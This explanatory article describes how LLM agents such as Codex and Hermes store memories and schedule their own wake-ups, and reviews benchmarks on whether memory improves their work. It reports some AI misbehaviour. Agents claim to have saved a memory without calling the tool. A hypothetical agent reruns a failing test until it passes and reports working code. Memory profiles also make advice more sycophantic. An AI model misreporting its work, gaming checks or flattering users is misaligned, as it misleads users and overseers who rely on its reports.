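# Persistent memory and self-scheduled work in LLM agents: reliability, user control and the reversal of learned preferences

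## What do these agents store, and how do they wake themselves?

Companies have added persistent memory and self-scheduled work to AI agents, mostly since 2025. An agent here is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can edit files, run commands or send messages as well as answer questions. Persistent memory is text or records that the agent's software keeps outside the model and supplies to it in later sessions. Self-scheduled work consists of wake-ups, which are runs started by a timer or an event instead of a new message from the user. OpenAI added both to Codex, its coding agent, on April 16, 2026. *Codex for (almost) everything* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced a preview of memory for "personal preferences, corrections and information that took time to gather". Codex could now also schedule future work for itself and continue a task over days or weeks.

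More than 3 million developers used Codex every week at that point, by OpenAI's count. The update went first to people signed in to the desktop app, and memory was to follow for enterprise and education customers and for users in the EU and the UK. OpenAI presented memory as a way to get faster and better results without writing long custom instructions. What the software stores and what starts it matter because a remark made in May can shape a job in July, and with wake-ups that job may start while the user is asleep.

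### Why a session starts empty

A language model keeps no running record of its work, so it can use only what it learned in training and what is in its context window, the text it can read at one time. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how that text grows during a job. When the model requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, the Codex program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the user.

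On a long job, the accumulated output fills the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the session with a summary and continues. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it as the company's first model natively trained to work across several context windows using compaction, over millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

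Compaction lets a session continue but carries nothing into the next one. A new session's prompt holds the standing instructions, whatever files the software loads and the new request. The earlier conversation may still be on disk, but the model cannot read it unless something puts it back into the prompt. *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who tells Codex mid-session not to use `unwrap()` in production code. This Rust call crashes the program when a value is missing. Without memory, the correction is lost when the session ends, and the programmer has to make it again the following week.

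### How Codex turns sessions into memories

Codex fills this gap with a background pipeline, which runs only if the user has turned memory on. According to OpenAI's *Memories Pipeline (Core)* (2026), a note in the Codex code repository, the pipeline starts when a new main session opens. Temporary sessions don't trigger it, nor do sessions of sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent launches for part of a job. According to OpenAI's user documentation, *Memories*, Codex skips very short threads (OpenAI's term for a conversation with its history). It also waits until a thread has been idle for some time, to avoid summarizing unfinished work, and can skip a round when the user's usage quota runs low.

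The next step is extraction. Codex has a record of each thread's messages, tool calls and tool results, which researchers call a trajectory. According to *Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), a small, cheap model reads this record and writes a detailed note of specific facts, decisions and preferences, and a short recap of what the session achieved. Codex runs several extractions in parallel, one for each idle thread, and redacts secrets such as passwords from the generated text.

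The results go into a folder on the user's own machine, `~/.codex/memories/`, which holds summaries, durable entries, recent inputs and supporting evidence from earlier threads. A second model then consolidates the notes from all these threads into a common store. This merging can turn a remark about one file into a rule about a whole project. Researchers call such a rule, inferred from trajectories and then stored, an abstraction.

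OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), another repository note, describes separate software packages for reading and writing memories. The reading package inserts memories into the model's instructions at the start of a session, parses the model's citations of memories and records which ones it used. Because reading and writing are independent, a user can stop one and keep the other. Vaughan (2026), in *Memory Lifecycle Management*, describes a setting that lets Codex keep reading old memories but stops it from writing new ones. Other settings exclude old threads from extraction and let memories expire after a period without use.

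The `unwrap()` correction can be lost or changed at several of these stages. The extracting model has to find one sentence among what may be thousands of lines of tool output. It has to treat that sentence as a lasting preference rather than advice for that session, and keep the qualification "in production code", since the same programmer may accept `unwrap()` in tests. The consolidating model then has to preserve the qualification while merging the note with others about Rust. No step routinely copies the user's words, so a later session receives a model's paraphrase, possibly of another model's paraphrase. That paraphrase is available only after the thread has gone idle and a later session has triggered the pipeline, so a second session that starts ten minutes after the correction may well run without it.

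The details change quickly. Vaughan named different default extraction models in two articles written a week apart in April 2026. The larger change came on October 27, when Codex 0.165.0 made "memory v2" the default for new profiles and let users import memories from other agents into it, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The stages described above are from the first version, which OpenAI documented in the spring.

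### Notes that the agent edits itself

Other agents have no separate pipeline. One is OpenClaw, the open-source agent that, according to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, led the large companies to pursue always-on assistants. It keeps its memory in a workspace, a folder of plain text files. One file holds long-term notes, dated files log each day, and others hold the agent's instructions, its persona and a description of the user. The model writes to the folder as it works, with the same tools it uses for any other file, and the user can open the files in a text editor.

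Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has a much smaller memory than Codex. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* specifies two files. `MEMORY.md` holds up to 2,200 characters of the agent's notes on its environment, its projects and lessons learned, and `USER.md` holds up to 1,375 characters about the user's preferences and habits. Together they come to about 1,300 tokens, or some 13 to 25 short entries. All of it goes into every session's prompt, whereas Codex can gather far more and then has to select from it. When a new entry would exceed the limit, the memory tool returns an error with the current entries attached, and the model has to shorten or remove something before it can save. The model therefore has to prune constantly and judge what the user can do without.

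Hermes keeps all past conversations in a searchable database, and a search returns the original messages rather than a summary. But these messages enter the model's context only if it searches for them, whereas the two small files are always there.

Hermes copies both files into the prompt when a session opens and does not update that copy until the next session, which saves money by letting it reuse the already processed beginning of the prompt. If the user corrects a preference mid-session, Hermes saves the new entry to disk at once, but the old one stays in the prompt. This hardly matters in a terminal, where each launch starts a new session. On Telegram or Discord, however, a single session can run for weeks, through restarts and crashes, and Nous Research advises users to end such sessions themselves so that the new notes take effect.

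The Hermes manual reports that the most common complaint about saving memories is that the agent promised to remember something and then did not. According to Nous Research, in the large majority of those cases the model wrote a confirmation but never called the memory tool, which is common in small models with fewer than roughly 30 billion parameters. Nous Research also removed the command that replaced an entire entry, because models used it to change a phrase and deleted the other facts in the entry. It also warns against running two agents on one memory folder, because each builds on the other's entries until the notes end up in a state that neither the agents nor the user intended.

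ChatGPT no longer stores its memory as a list of entries. In April 2024 it began by remembering facts that users asked it to keep, and a year later it could draw on all past chats, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a new version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that curates memories from the chat history. The process produces a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, and users can edit it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists stale memories among the problems that led to the redesign. These are statements that were true when stored but no longer are, such as a note that the user is in Lisbon when they flew home a week ago.

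In June 2026, Codex and ChatGPT did not share one memory, although the same company makes both and a person may use them under one account. Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, found that Codex in the terminal read only its local files, so it did not receive preferences stated in ChatGPT conversations. However, a Codex task opened from ChatGPT's sidebar could access the cloud memory. A user who changed a preference in one place could therefore find the old one still applied in the other. Vaughan expected the two stores to converge over time.

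### Instructions, memories and weights

Agents take direction from several sources, and the differences between them matter when an instruction has to change. In Codex, users write `AGENTS.md`, a file that holds a team's coding standards, test commands and conventions. It sits in the repository with the code, so colleagues can read it, and version control shows who changed each line. The agent writes its memories itself. OpenAI advises users to keep any rule that must always apply in `AGENTS.md` or other project documents, and to treat memories as "a helpful local recall layer". It also calls the memory files "generated state" and says users may inspect them but should not rely on hand edits as their main means of control, which is sensible because a background process rewrites the files.

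Neither kind of text changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training and shared by all users of a given model. When an agent appears to learn from a user, the change is in the text the model reads before it starts. Text is far easier to inspect and remove than anything in the weights, and it remains when the user switches to a newer model. But a stored preference has no more force than any other paragraph in the prompt, so the model can overlook it, misread it, or apply it where it does not belong.

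### Fresh runs, resumed threads and heartbeats

A wake-up needs a time, a task and some starting text, and Codex offers two main ways to supply the starting text. OpenAI's *Automations* calls the first a standalone automation. It starts a fresh run on a schedule, with a saved prompt and no history, and reports its findings to an inbox in the app. A team might use one to summarize the last day's code changes every morning. If a run has nothing to report, Codex archives it.

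A thread automation returns to an existing conversation with its history intact. One that repeats at a regular interval is a heartbeat, which is nearly the same word OpenAI uses. The interval can be a few minutes, to check whether a long command has finished, or a day or a week. OpenAI tells users to write a prompt that will still work after many repetitions, covering what to do at each wake-up, how to judge whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask. OpenClaw's heartbeat similarly prompts the model at a fixed interval to look through a checklist file and act if something needs attention.

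Fresh runs and resumed threads lose information in different ways. A fresh run has access only to its prompt, the project's files and whatever memory supplies, so a correction the user made in yesterday's results is lost unless it has reached one of those. A resumed thread contains the correction, but if the thread wakes every few minutes for a week, its history grows and compaction begins to replace it with summaries. Both run without asking for approval where an organization's policy permits that.

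Scheduled and other unattended runs can also revise the stored text that guides later runs. OpenAI's examples of automations include a prompt for a daily run that reads the past day's Codex sessions, looks for problems with particular skills (stored instructions for a recurring kind of task) and rewrites those skills where there is good reason. Hermes has a similar built-in review, which follows a turn of conversation and may save a memory or change a skill without a request from the user.

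### Who sets the time, and who chooses the task?

Product names don't reliably show how much an agent does on its own. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), an independent reading of Codex's source code, proposes a simpler test, which is to ask who decides when the agent wakes and who holds the task list. The table applies these two questions somewhat more widely than the article does and adds the vendor as a possible answer, because in several products neither the user nor the model sets the schedule.

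| Mechanism | Who sets the time | Who chooses the task |
|---|---|---|
| Codex standalone automation | The user, by a schedule | The user, in a saved prompt |
| Codex thread automation | The user, or Codex on the user's request | The user, in a saved prompt |
| `/goal` in Codex and Claude Code | The model, which continues until it meets a test | The user, who defines the test |
| "Auto-dream" in Claude Code | The vendor's code | The vendor's code |
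| OpenClaw heartbeat | The user, by an interval | The user's checklist, with the model judging what needs action |
| ChatGPT Pulse (retired) | The vendor, every morning | The model |
| Codex Persistent mode (in testing, August 2026) | The model | The model, within the user's authorization |

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto-dream routine, known from leaked source code. Once 24 hours have passed and five sessions have accumulated, the routine starts a sub-agent to consolidate memories. It runs without a prompt and can only consolidate memories.

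*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes Persistent mode as the first system in which the model decides both when to work and what to work on. The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. OpenAI had already announced in April that Codex could schedule its own future work. The same release let Codex propose tasks based on memory and connected apps, for instance by pointing out unanswered comments in a Google document. But the user had either assigned the long task or had to accept the proposal. Pulse, a daily ChatGPT briefing, also came close, since the model chose the topics, but it ran at a fixed hour. OpenAI retired Pulse on June 17, 2026, after nine months. According to *Fix the Code*, one reason was that it kept returning to matters users had settled weeks before.

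### Persistent mode

WIRED reported on August 27, 2026 that OpenAI was developing a Persistent mode for Codex, based on code in the public repository. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* interprets the mode's instructions as describing an ordinary agent loop that sleeps and schedules its own next check, which is more modest than the never-stopping agent in the headlines that followed. When the software queries the model again without a new user request, the model is supposed to look for useful follow-up work. It checks every one to three minutes during active work and less often when progress is slow.

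Before each sleep, the model has to write down the goal, the recent state of the work, the criteria for completion and the time of the next check. This checkpoint is a small memory that has to preserve the job through a compaction or a cleared context. The article illustrates the cycle with a hypothetical case in which Codex repairs an unreliable software test and leaves itself a note to watch the automated checks that run on a server after every change. At one wake-up, Codex finds that the checks have failed. It reads the logs, attributes the failure to a network fault, postpones its next wake-up and reports only when everything has passed. It also notices two similar risks in the same file and asks before changing them.

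It asks because of a rule in the template: "Persistence does not broaden that scope." The model still needs approval for changes to outside systems beyond what the user authorized. Other instructions tell it not to repeat messages, to rely on existing completion notices where a product offers them, and not to end a monitoring task that the user wanted to continue. Because the model also decides how often to check, that last instruction leaves the cost of monitoring without a built-in limit. These instructions are all prompt text showing what OpenAI wants the model to do, while the sandbox enforces limits by blocking commands outside the permitted area.

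Reports differed on how a user would limit an unattended run. Infobae's *Los humanos no son necesarios con esta IA de OpenAI* (2026) reported that users could cap both its computing power and its duration. *Fix the Code*, which worked from the repository and so is closer to the code, found the mode listed in the reasoning-effort menu beside low, medium and max, with the label "Continue working until put to sleep". In that account, persistence is a level of reasoning effort with no end point of its own.

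It remains unconfirmed whether Persistent mode has reached users. At the end of August, the code still marked it as disabled in requests to OpenAI's servers, and the company had no immediate plans to release it, as Infobae also reported. Releasebot's collection of Codex release notes from October 27 to November 18, 2026, does not mention it. OpenAI nonetheless presented always-on agents under another name, Dots, at its developer conference on September 29. They continue their tasks between conversations and work with connected apps. electrikman.ru's *Главные анонсы OpenAI DevDay 2026 для разработчиков* describes a gradual rollout to eligible accounts, along with Codex tasks that keep running in the cloud after the user turns off their computer.

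## Does remembering make an agent's work better?

OpenAI promises that memory will bring faster and better results. This combines two claims, that users will have to repeat fewer corrections and that the work itself will improve. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents can repeat far fewer mistakes, provided the software does more than store the correction. There is much less evidence that the finished work improves.

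### From a correction to a rule

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *TellOnce* from one person's real corrections to coding agents. In 32 long transcripts, they found 142 cases in which they could match a correction to behavior that violated it. From these they made 19 tasks with 29 checks on matters such as cleanup, workflow and style, and they removed the relevant preference from each task's wording. Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

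With no record of past corrections, the agents met 31.6% of the checks. With Mem0, a memory system that retrieves stored notes resembling the current request, they met 42.5%. Putting a full list of plain-language rules in the prompt raised compliance to 55.0%, and narrowing the list to the relevant rules made almost no difference (54.0%). Compliance was highest, at 70.1%, when the same relevant preferences were rewritten with a stated scope and explicit criteria, and a checker applied them to the agent's behavior. In many of the remaining failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated it in its plan, but then didn't follow it in the work it delivered.

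TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built on this result, is added to an existing agent. Suppose an agent is reorganizing code and the user tells it to keep the reasons for workarounds in this project. A background learner first checks whether the message contains a correction that could matter again. It can use the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to, but it must base the rule on the user's own words. It then records the requested behavior, its scope (here, one project), and any conditions and exceptions. Instructions for a single task don't become lasting rules, and remarks whose meaning or scope stays unclear don't become active rules.

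The same learner compares later feedback with the existing rules and can reuse, revise or replace one of them or add another. If the user later says that the explanation of a workaround can be deleted once the bug is fixed, the learner should add an exception to the old rule instead of storing a second rule that conflicts with it. TellOnce drops a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it. This guards against losing requirements unnoticed, but it also keeps a preference in force after the user has stopped caring about it.

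TellOnce then tries to attach a check to each rule. Code can check simple rules that apply everywhere, while a language model checks rules that need interpretation, using the relevant evidence. Before using a check, the system generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside its scope. A separate model call labels these examples without seeing the expected answers, and the check has to get every one right. If it still fails after up to three rounds of revision, the rule remains as guidance or stays inactive. In later tasks, TellOnce shows the agent the rules that apply and a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. It can then block a proposed action or send a draft reply back for revision.

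To test the whole process, Zhou and colleagues had three simulated users correct agents during a learning phase. They then froze everything each system had stored and set new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, a benchmark in which the agent's information changes as it works, and from a set of group-travel plans. The table gives the share of answers that violated at least one of the user's preferences, and the agents' task scores on each benchmark's own scale. PGMem, which links memories to a model of the user, was the strongest competing system.

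| Model and tasks | Violations, no memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce | Task score, no memory | Task score, TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% | 57.5 | 56.3 |
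| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 53.7 | 53.4 |

Violations fell in every setting, though Haiku still broke a preference in more than two-thirds of its ClawArena answers. Much of the improvement came from simply having well-formed rules. Adding the selected rules to the prompt as plain text lowered Luna's violation rate on ClawArena to 49.8%, and the checks and repairs lowered it further to 34.7%. On the travel tasks, the text alone produced nearly all of the reduction. The quality of the rules a system extracts from a correction may therefore matter as much as enforcing them.

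Zhou and colleagues used only three simulated users, and the results varied widely. Simulated users are also probably more consistent than real ones. The researchers did not equalize the computation each method used, and they evaluated rule revision mainly through controlled tests of individual components, not with people whose preferences change repeatedly.

### Recalling a preference without acting on it

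Working habits are easy to state as rules, but personal preferences, including health needs, often affect an answer only indirectly. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave 16 systems conversations from 50 invented users and tested 1,000 preferences twice, in separate sessions. The "Know" test asks about the preference directly, for instance whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The "Act" test makes a request that the preference should affect, such as for a place and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. The utilization rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the system also acts on, so a system that recalls 90 and acts on 45 of them scores 50%.

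The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation history in its context window, acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. GPT-4o-mini with the full history acted on 16.3%, but adding Mem0 to the same model raised this to 54.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that memory software helps by presenting information in a form the model can use more easily. Systems were least likely to act on the health preferences they recalled, and next least likely to act on emotional and therapy-related ones, although they recalled the latter best.

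Feng and colleagues then examined why Mem0 failed the Act test in the 722 cases where it had passed the Know test. They reran each case with the original conversation excerpt in the prompt, and then with the preference stated explicitly. Adding the excerpt fixed 30.7% of cases, which means the search had missed it. Stating the preference fixed another 53.0%, in which the model had not identified the preference from the excerpt. In the remaining 16.2%, the model did not follow the preference even when it was stated.

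When users had stated the preference outright, the search was the most common cause of failure, at 48.7%. It can miss a stored note about pollen when the user asks for picnic spots, because that request doesn't resemble the note the way a question about allergies would. Mem0 recalled 97.7% of preferences that users stated directly but only 30.9% of those that came up in passing, for example in an email the user wanted polished.

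The users were synthetic, and a language model judged the answers. All the dedicated memory systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, so their scores may understate what the same software could do now. But the gap also appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model.

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) found similar failures in a simulated household robot that moves objects. Each test gave the robot the same goal in the same room twice. The first instruction contained everything the robot needed, while the second required it to remember something, such as which mug was the user's favorite. The right memory was always among those supplied, so a failed search could not explain the errors. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 85.1% when a task needed one memory, and to 63.9% when it combined two. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rates were 94.0%, 63.7% and 33.3%.

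These models are old now, but their pattern of errors is still informative. They could usually identify an object by its personal meaning to the user, but had far more trouble with routines, such as which things go where in a user's home-office setup. They tended to fall back on common sense, which worked only when the user's habits were ordinary. Giving them more memories added noise and lowered performance. Summarizing the memories hardly helped and sometimes hurt the smaller models, since the full record of an earlier task also served as a worked example. This is a reason to be cautious about memory designs that keep only short summaries.

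### What memory benchmarks measure

Many memory tests could not have revealed this gap because they test only recall. *LongMemEval* (2024) covers five abilities: finding a fact, combining facts from several sessions, reasoning about time, keeping up with changed facts, and declining to answer when the history contains no answer. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, and every correct answer is a fact that someone explicitly stated in the conversation. A high score is therefore good evidence that storage and search work, but weak evidence that an agent will apply what it remembers to a task such as planning a suitable picnic.

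*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can act on what they remember. Its 701 tasks average about seven parts, and later parts depend on earlier ones. An agent may buy a television in one session and need a stand that fits it in another, or plan a trip on which a new traveler wants a hotel rated at least two levels above an earlier traveler's. Agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo, a recall test, completed few of these tasks.

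However, a low score can reflect a weak model as well as a weak memory. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small model, and every type of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. In the TellOnce experiments, which took their travel plans from the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 91 with every method, including no memory. The results aren't directly comparable, because the TellOnce runs kept each task's history available from one part to the next. But they suggest that a capable model needs little help from a memory system when it already has the history.

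Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business procedures, with 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. An agent might have to look up a booking, check the policy, calculate a fee and get confirmation before it changes anything. The benchmark measures completion, cost, the user's experience and consistency. Its measure of consistency, pass^5, is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all five runs. This standard is strict, since an agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run would pass only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of tasks. GPT-5.1 without memory passed about 30% of the travel tasks.

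None of these benchmarks scores the agent's decision whether to store a remark. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) points out that tests usually present the background information together with the questions, which mixes up storage failures with search failures. In its own test, facts arrive one at a time, and the agent must keep or discard each one before seeing any related question. But the facts come from a relation-extraction dataset, and deciding whether to keep them is simpler than judging what a user meant by a casual request.

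*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) comes closer to that problem by giving models four options. A model should remember "I always prefer dark mode" but apply a request for APA citations only to the current report. It should look up a restaurant's opening hours again next month, and ask the user what "make it like last time" means if it could refer to several things. On 70 test items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 81.4% of the time and wrongly kept something in 5.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, wrongly kept something in 24.3% of cases.

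Sonnet recognized only half of the 12 cases in which it should have asked the user a question. Its accuracy dropped to 52.9% when it had to choose by calling a tool instead of naming a label, although the two prompts also differed in other ways. The models in this test could see the later situation in which the memory would matter, whereas Codex's background pipeline has to decide without knowing the next task, which is harder.

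Models that write their own notes keep a great deal, including passing remarks. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five assistants took notes after everyday chats, such as planning a dinner menu or organizing a garage. When the user had made a passing remark touching on anxiety, numbers or forms, 78–100% of each model's notes mentioned it, compared with 0–5% after the same chat without the remark. The effect on later answers was much smaller. Only DeepSeek clearly left out more decision-relevant information when the chat had included the remark, by 8 percentage points.

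### The cost of remembering too much

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents (2026)* describes storing every interaction verbatim as "almost always wrong", because small talk and repeated confirmations make useful entries harder to find. How much to discard depends on the job. A casual chat assistant can safely miss most things, but a medical agent must not miss a drug allergy.

Models with memory also bring up memories that an answer doesn't need. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,700 test items built around 20 users to measure irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement and repetition. The repetition score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers to different questions, compared as numerical vectors, so a higher score means more variety. Across six models and four kinds of memory, adding memory lowered a model's overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%.

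On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a more elaborate system. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing in the store was relevant. The models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention per word as they gave the user's question. An agent without memory can hardly bring up the user's interests, so its near-perfect score is expected. The drop measures only the harm from memory, not any benefit.

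However, memory systems with better recall also tend to be more intrusive. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS scored 77.9 on LoCoMo's recall questions, compared with 48.7 for plain retrieval, but on OP-Bench it scored 41.9, compared with 56.0. A developer who chose between the two by recall score would have picked the more intrusive one. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the retrieved memories, but this only partly reduced the problem and often made the useful personalization worse.

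Excessive agreement is the more serious problem when people ask for advice. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested for it with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. A language model classified the answers and matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

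Without any context, the models gave such answers from 30% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

The profiles were drawn from the full conversations, yet providing the full conversations had much smaller effects on the three affected models, at 12, 2 and 4 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which accompanied the profile, mattered more than the personal details. Llama 4 Scout again differed from the other models. Its rate rose by 25 points with the full conversations and by 15 even with unrelated synthetic chats.

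In a separate test on political topics, the students rated how closely explanations by two of the models matched their own views. Having the conversation in context raised these ratings only to the extent that the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

The researchers could not study commercial memory features directly, so they built the profiles with a simple prompt, and all the participants were students. The 45-point figure therefore should not be used as an estimate for today's ChatGPT or Gemini. GPT 5.1's result also shows that a profile does not always make a model more agreeable. When it does, an overly agreeable answer may be saved in the notes that the model reads in later sessions.

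### Where the gain is established

Following a user's preferences more closely did not make the TellOnce agents better at their tasks. Their scores stayed within about 1.6 points of those of agents without memory, and were slightly lower in five of the six settings. A user who wants temporary files deleted still benefits when the agent deletes them, whether or not this raises the benchmark score.

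Agents did somewhat better work when they remembered feedback on its quality. Zhou and colleagues let TellOnce learn from 60 tasks in SWE-Together, a benchmark of interactive coding sessions in which a simulated user points out problems, and tested it on 49 others. It raised the score of the first version delivered from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. After the usual exchange with the user, the advantage was 0.6 points with Luna and 5.4 with Sol. Microsoft (2026) tested its own product on business procedures and reported that its agents did about 5% better on STATE-Bench and a similar benchmark when they could store how to carry out a task.

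The evidence that memory helps is strongest for explicit working preferences that recur across coding, workspace and planning tasks, when the software gives each preference a scope and checks the result. Agents also need memory when a request refers to the past, as in the favorite mug example. The measured improvements in code quality and customer service are small. In health matters, agents often recall information but fail to use it, and in personal disputes, a user profile can make their advice worse.

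Whether memory speeds up work is largely untested, because none of these experiments timed the people involved. TellOnce's learning and checking also add computation. The benefits of memory depend on the stored rule being right, because an agent that follows a bad rule can do worse than one with no memory.

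## How does a mistake enter memory and spread?

Suppose a coding agent sees a software test fail, reruns it without changing anything and sees it pass. The agent infers that failures in this group of tests come from network faults and stores a rule to rerun any that fail. A week later, a programming error makes one of the tests fail about half the time. The agent retrieves the rule, reruns the test until it passes and reports that the code works. Its record of the job now contains a failure, a rerun and a pass, which looks like more evidence for the rule. When a background step searches that record for lessons, it may well store a second rule, that failures in these tests go away on a rerun.

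*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls the two ways the mistake spreads here propagation and reproduction. Propagation means the agent reuses an old entry, as when it retrieved its rule and reran the test, while reproduction means the same error appears in a new entry. If a user deletes the first rule, it stops propagating, but the second rule remains, and so does the misleading job record from which the agent could infer a third.

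In this example, the agent made the faulty inference itself. False entries can also come from web pages or messages, and true entries can become outdated. These entries can spread in the same ways.

### Copying past work

The early evidence was about how mistakes spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store whole past jobs, each made up of a request and what the agent did about it. When a new request arrives, the software finds the jobs with the most similar requests and puts them in the prompt as examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and another identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini.

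The more a new request resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. This is useful if the old job went well, but otherwise the agent tends to copy the mistake, and the new job then becomes an example for later ones. The harm depends on what the agent keeps in memory, so the researchers compared four policies, and the table gives the agents' success rates.

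| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished job | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Jobs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Jobs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every finished job in memory led to worse results than adding nothing, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. To see how much of this came from errors in memory, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The corrected version did better than the ordinary one from the start. Its lead then grew when memory took in every finished job, or every job that a language model approved. Under the strict check, the ordinary version caught up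 after about 2,000 jobs.

They also tested a rule that deleted a job from memory once the agent had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average result of the tasks it guided was poor. When results were scored against the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Some of the deleted jobs resembled the new requests but were of little use to the agent. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the judge sometimes discarded good examples.

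The strict check stood in for a human reviewer and relied on correct answers, which a working agent seldom has. A coding agent's test suite is the closest equivalent to those answers, but the rerun rule shows how even a test suite can mislead.

### Ten rounds with four kinds of memory

Xiong and colleagues worked with records of whole jobs, but products such as Codex also store rules inferred from those records. Wang and colleagues asked whether an agent should keep such rules at all. They tested three open models in three text-based simulations. ALFWorld sets household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on the dining table, WebShop asks the agent to buy a product that fits a description, and ScienceWorld sets elementary science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and gave the agent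 a separate set of test tasks. They ran the procedure with three random seeds.

One memory design stored trajectories and their outcomes, another stored abstractions, and a third stored both. In Anti-Persistence, the researchers' own design, the agent stored trajectories, used them to write temporary guidance for the current task, and then discarded that guidance. The baseline without memory was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed after the tenth round.

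| Model and benchmark | No memory (ReAct) | Trajectories | Abstractions | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
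| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

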